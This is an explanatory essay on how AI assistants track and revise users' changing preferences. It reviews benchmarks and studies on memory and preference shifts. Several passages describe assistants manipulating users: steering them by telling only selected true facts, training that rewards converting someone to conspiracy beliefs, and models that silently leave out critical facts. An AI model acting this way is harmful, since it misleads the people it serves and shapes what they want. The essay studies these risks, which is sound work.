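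$$R_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here θ*ₜ* is her preference in round *t*, *rₜ* is the reward they received, and α is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. If the best fixed pair would have earned 800 points, their target is about 506. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

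Their methods keep regret to roughly *T*^(3/4), or roughly the square root of *T* if she and the assistant agree in advance on a code she can use to tell it which policy to follow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it. The code helps because the assistant no longer has to learn by trial and error how to respond after a change.

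These guarantees cover changing preferences but not growing awareness. They assume a fixed, finite set of possible preferences, so a concern about noise would have to be in the set from the start. They also assume that the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what happens in the game, but a bad night in a hotel the assistant booked might make the traveller notice noise.

The second restriction matters for the proof. Suppose she has three possible preferences but only two actions to signal them with, and the assistant scores a point each time it guesses her preference correctly. An opponent who picks her preference after seeing all earlier rounds can always pick one that the assistant will guess at most half the time. With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the pair score at least one sixth of a point per round less than that code on average,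 however long they play. But that opponent chooses preferences to cause as many mistakes as possible. The traveller's discoveries may depend on her earlier trips and still be much easier to follow.

### Do current models notice that a preference has changed?

An assistant can keep a good record of old preferences and still fail to notice when one needs revising. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month history of conversations with an assistant, averaging about 4,300 turns. In one example, a user who liked Socratic discussion wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. A conversation mentions her new job but not her new preference. The model must later choose which of five replies suits her now. When a user's preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the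 old preference.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall that low because the researchers had kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, got wrong when they saw them without the history.

Two further measures separate a failure to update from other mistakes. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors fell evenly on the four wrong options. Accuracy was also lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones for all 25 models, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Both effects are consistent but small, so most of the errors in the main test must have other causes.

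A smaller test of two newer models, using 200 questions, is more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so the length of the history did not explain their errors. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. People could usually infer the change without that sentence. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, their majority vote picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 items.

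Searching the history for relevant passages made matters worse. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A search for the old preference is unlikely to find a conversation about a new job, because that conversation does not mention styles of discussion. Similarly, an assistant that looked up only the traveller's remarks about trains could miss that she now has a baby.

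The same paper suggests that an assistant should not revise inferred preferences too readily either. The researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, and each person named six preferences that a planned event might affect. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and some of those ratings might have moved without the event. An assistant that assumed a large change after every event would therefore usually be wrong. It could ask the person instead, but the multiple-choice test does not allow that.

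Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, study preferences about the assistant's behaviour, such as whether it should confirm before acting. They simulated four users over 99 sessions each. Each user had 14 such preferences for work and 14 for personal life, and five of these 28 changed after an event such as the assistant sending a message too early.

To score on a changed preference, an agent had to choose correctly both before and after the change, so one that always chose the same default would score zero. Agents that kept a running file of notes succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory and between 10.8% and 15.0% for three systems that searched stored messages or extracts. Agents that were told the current preference scored 98.3%. The four users had only 20 changed preferences among them, so the exact figures could easily shift, but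 agents did far better when told a preference than when they had to infer it.

The systems that relied on search often failed to retrieve what they had stored. In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder. Every system saved the objection, but only the notes file provided it when the agent next had to decide whether to send a reminder.

A different problem with the notes was that they could record a preference without its context. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, agents with notes got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to take one task at a time, and the agent applied this at work too. The second column of the traveller's table is meant to prevent this mistake.

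### Steering through disclosure

The main objection to revisable preferences is that the assistant helps decide what the person discovers. Suppose the traveller's assistant gets better ratings for flights than for trains. It tells her that railways cancel trains but never mentions that airlines cancel flights. She comes to prefer flying, and the assistant updates its record. Everything it told her was true, and from the record alone this looks like a discovery that rightly replaced an old preference. Kim and colleagues' simulated users could not be misled this way, because a fixed tree determined everything they could come to want.

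*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward such influence. In its example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out opposed to them, so he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. An assistant that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it expects the interaction to last more than two steps.

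Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the reward for converting him, but it causes what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and give no weight to what he might want later. The traveller's assistant also risks lock-in if it never revises the preferences it has learned, but if it always adopts the traveller's latest preferences, it could be rewarded for changing them.

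Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when a person changes. Each one either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that it leads to inaction in many settings. They suggest that there may be no simple solution, though they note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

The people who rate an assistant may not correct the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a reward model on 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering replies. The model sometimes scored such a reply above a better one, although it had no strong bias towards them. The paper warns that if ratings mostly measure people's immediate satisfaction, training on them may not be enough to protect users.

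Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers cannot avoid this influence by trying to be neutral. People form preferences partly through the tools they use, the order they see options in and the questions they answer, so any assistant will affect what its users want. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern this influence, and propose five constraints.

| Constraint | What it asks of the system |
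|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values |
| Reflective endorsement | Produce results that the person will still approve of later |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast the person's preferences move |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when less sure what the person wants |

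They define influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

$$\Delta(t) = d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)$$

Here *d* is a measure of distance. Bounded influence sets one limit on Δ at each step and another on its sum over time.

This constraint suits a recommender that slowly shortens its users' attention spans better than it suits a discovery. If the assistant honestly tells the traveller that both railways and airlines cancel trips, her preferences may change a great deal in one step. Misleading her might change them by the same amount, and Δ would not distinguish the two cases.

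Epistemic integrity looks more promising, but it depends on which beliefs the designer checks. Suppose trains and planes are equally likely to be cancelled, and the traveller had not considered either possibility. If the assistant tells her only about trains, her belief about trains becomes more accurate and her belief about planes gets no worse. The constraint detects the misleading effect only if the designer also checks her belief about which of the two is more reliable. Reflective endorsement may not detect it, because by then she likes flying.

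Kanwal and Tran present the constraints as a starting point and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. They also accept that doing little is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences come from something like addiction or discrimination.

Other safeguards don't require predicting what a person will come to want. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) shows how a stored preference can keep people from learning what they need to know. Five models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator out of the rain. Each question had a few critical facts that a good answer should include. When the model's memory also contained the line "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that left out a critical fact rose for every model, from a range of 4–16% to a range of 12–64%. Of the answers with such gaps, 78–96% gave no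 sign that anything was missing.

Some saved preferences can make it harder to revise both those preferences and others, even though nobody trained these models to steer their users. For example, if a traveller once asked for short answers, the model might leave out the fact that would have changed her mind about trains.

Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the memory also described the user as anxious. Telling the models not to omit important facts, and to admit any gaps, mostly produced admissions, and in most cases the gaps remained. Having the models list the essential points before they looked at the user's profile restored more of the missing facts in four of the five models. An assistant could do the same for the traveller by deciding what she ought to know about a trip before it consults its record of what she likes. It could also record which of them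 first raised each consideration, so that she can later check how many of her new preferences began as its suggestions.

### Which commitments should a discovery undo?

Sometimes a person wants the assistant to keep following an earlier preference even when she later asks for something else. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. Her instruction was useless if the assistant treats every new request as a revision, but if it never revises, she cannot undo the instruction when it turns out to be a mistake.

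The essay *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses a similar question about AI agents that bargain with one another. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best at the outset, whatever it observes later, but it may become aware of a possibility that the plan left out. A closed-minded agent then keeps to the plan anyway, while an open-minded one works out what it should have committed to at the outset if it had known of the possibility, and does that from then on.

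The essay's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver gets 1 point if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −9 if they crash. Her opponent can predict what she will do, so an ordinary opponent will swerve if she commits to never swerving. Then she sees that her opponent has not swerved, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never do.

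If she thinks she should have given such drivers a probability of 0.5 from the start, her commitment was worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 on average. Swerving when challenged would have been worth −1, so the open-minded driver swerves. She would keep her commitment at any probability below 0.2.

In Alice's case, this suggests asking whether she has thought of something that would have changed her original instruction. If she has realised that she sometimes needs sugar quickly for a medical reason, the assistant should make an exception. If she is only hungry, the rule should stand, because she foresaw hunger when she made it. She may not answer honestly while she is hungry, so the assistant could also ask her at a calmer time to list possible exceptions.

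Open-mindedness has a drawback that the essay accepts. If an ordinary opponent knows that the driver will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, he can make her think of them by refusing to swerve. In the comments on the essay, one person objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value, and another objects that agents could race to influence what the others become aware of. In defense of the approach, one reply is that it only encourages others to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know anyway.

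That reply seems too optimistic in the traveller's case. She would have wanted to know about train cancellations, but an airline that tells her only about those can still lead her to drop a sensible rule against short flights. Before reopening a commitment, the assistant should look for other facts that are relevant to the same choice.

### The ticket she can't return

The traveller's shorter route shows what caution and revision each contribute. A train that runs is worth 7.6 points to her on average and the bus is worth 7, so the assistant buys a non-refundable train ticket. Before the trip, she learns that the operator cancels three trains in ten, and a cancelled train leaves her with 0 points. The train is now worth 0.7 × 7.6 = 5.32 points. If she gave up the ticket and took the bus, she would lose a fare worth 2 points and end up with 7 − 2 = 5, so she keeps the ticket.

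A cautious assistant would have bought a refundable ticket, which would have taken 0.3 points off the total. She could then have returned it, paid for the bus on board and ended up with 6.7 points.

Suppose she makes the trip twelve times. She handles the first trip after the discovery herself and leaves the rest to the assistant. If the assistant doesn't revise the preferences it inferred, it keeps booking the train.

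| Assistant | First trip | Each later trip | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cautious nor revisable | 5.32 | 5.32 | 63.8 |
| Cautious only | 6.7 | 5.02 | 61.9 |
| Revisable only | 5.32 | 7 | 82.3 |
| Both | 6.7 | 7 | 83.7 |

Revision comes too late to help with the first ticket, but it accounts for nearly all of the gain over the year. Caution alone does slightly worse than using neither, because the assistant keeps paying for refund options that nobody uses and never learns to book the bus. For a one-time decision, such as buying a house, only the first column would matter, because revising the assistant's record afterwards would not help her.

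Caution is not always worthwhile, even on the first trip. The refundable ticket gains 1.38 points if she makes the discovery before she travels and loses 0.3 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of such a discovery is above about 18%. The assistant can't calculate the chance of something neither of them has thought of, but it could look at how often she has changed her plans after buying a ticket. When a mistake would be more harmful, a smaller chance is enough to justify caution.

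Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the two treatments can be combined in their model. If the principal names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities at each review, and the robot holds all the others constant, the outcome converges to the best one she could have. Either method alone guarantees only some improvement on where she started. But she still has to know all the attributes, and their interactive method relies on gradual changes, so it does not suit a non-refundable purchase.

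If the assistant already had the operator's cancellation record, it could have told her about it before buying anything. She would then have taken the bus on the first trip too and gotten the full 7 points.
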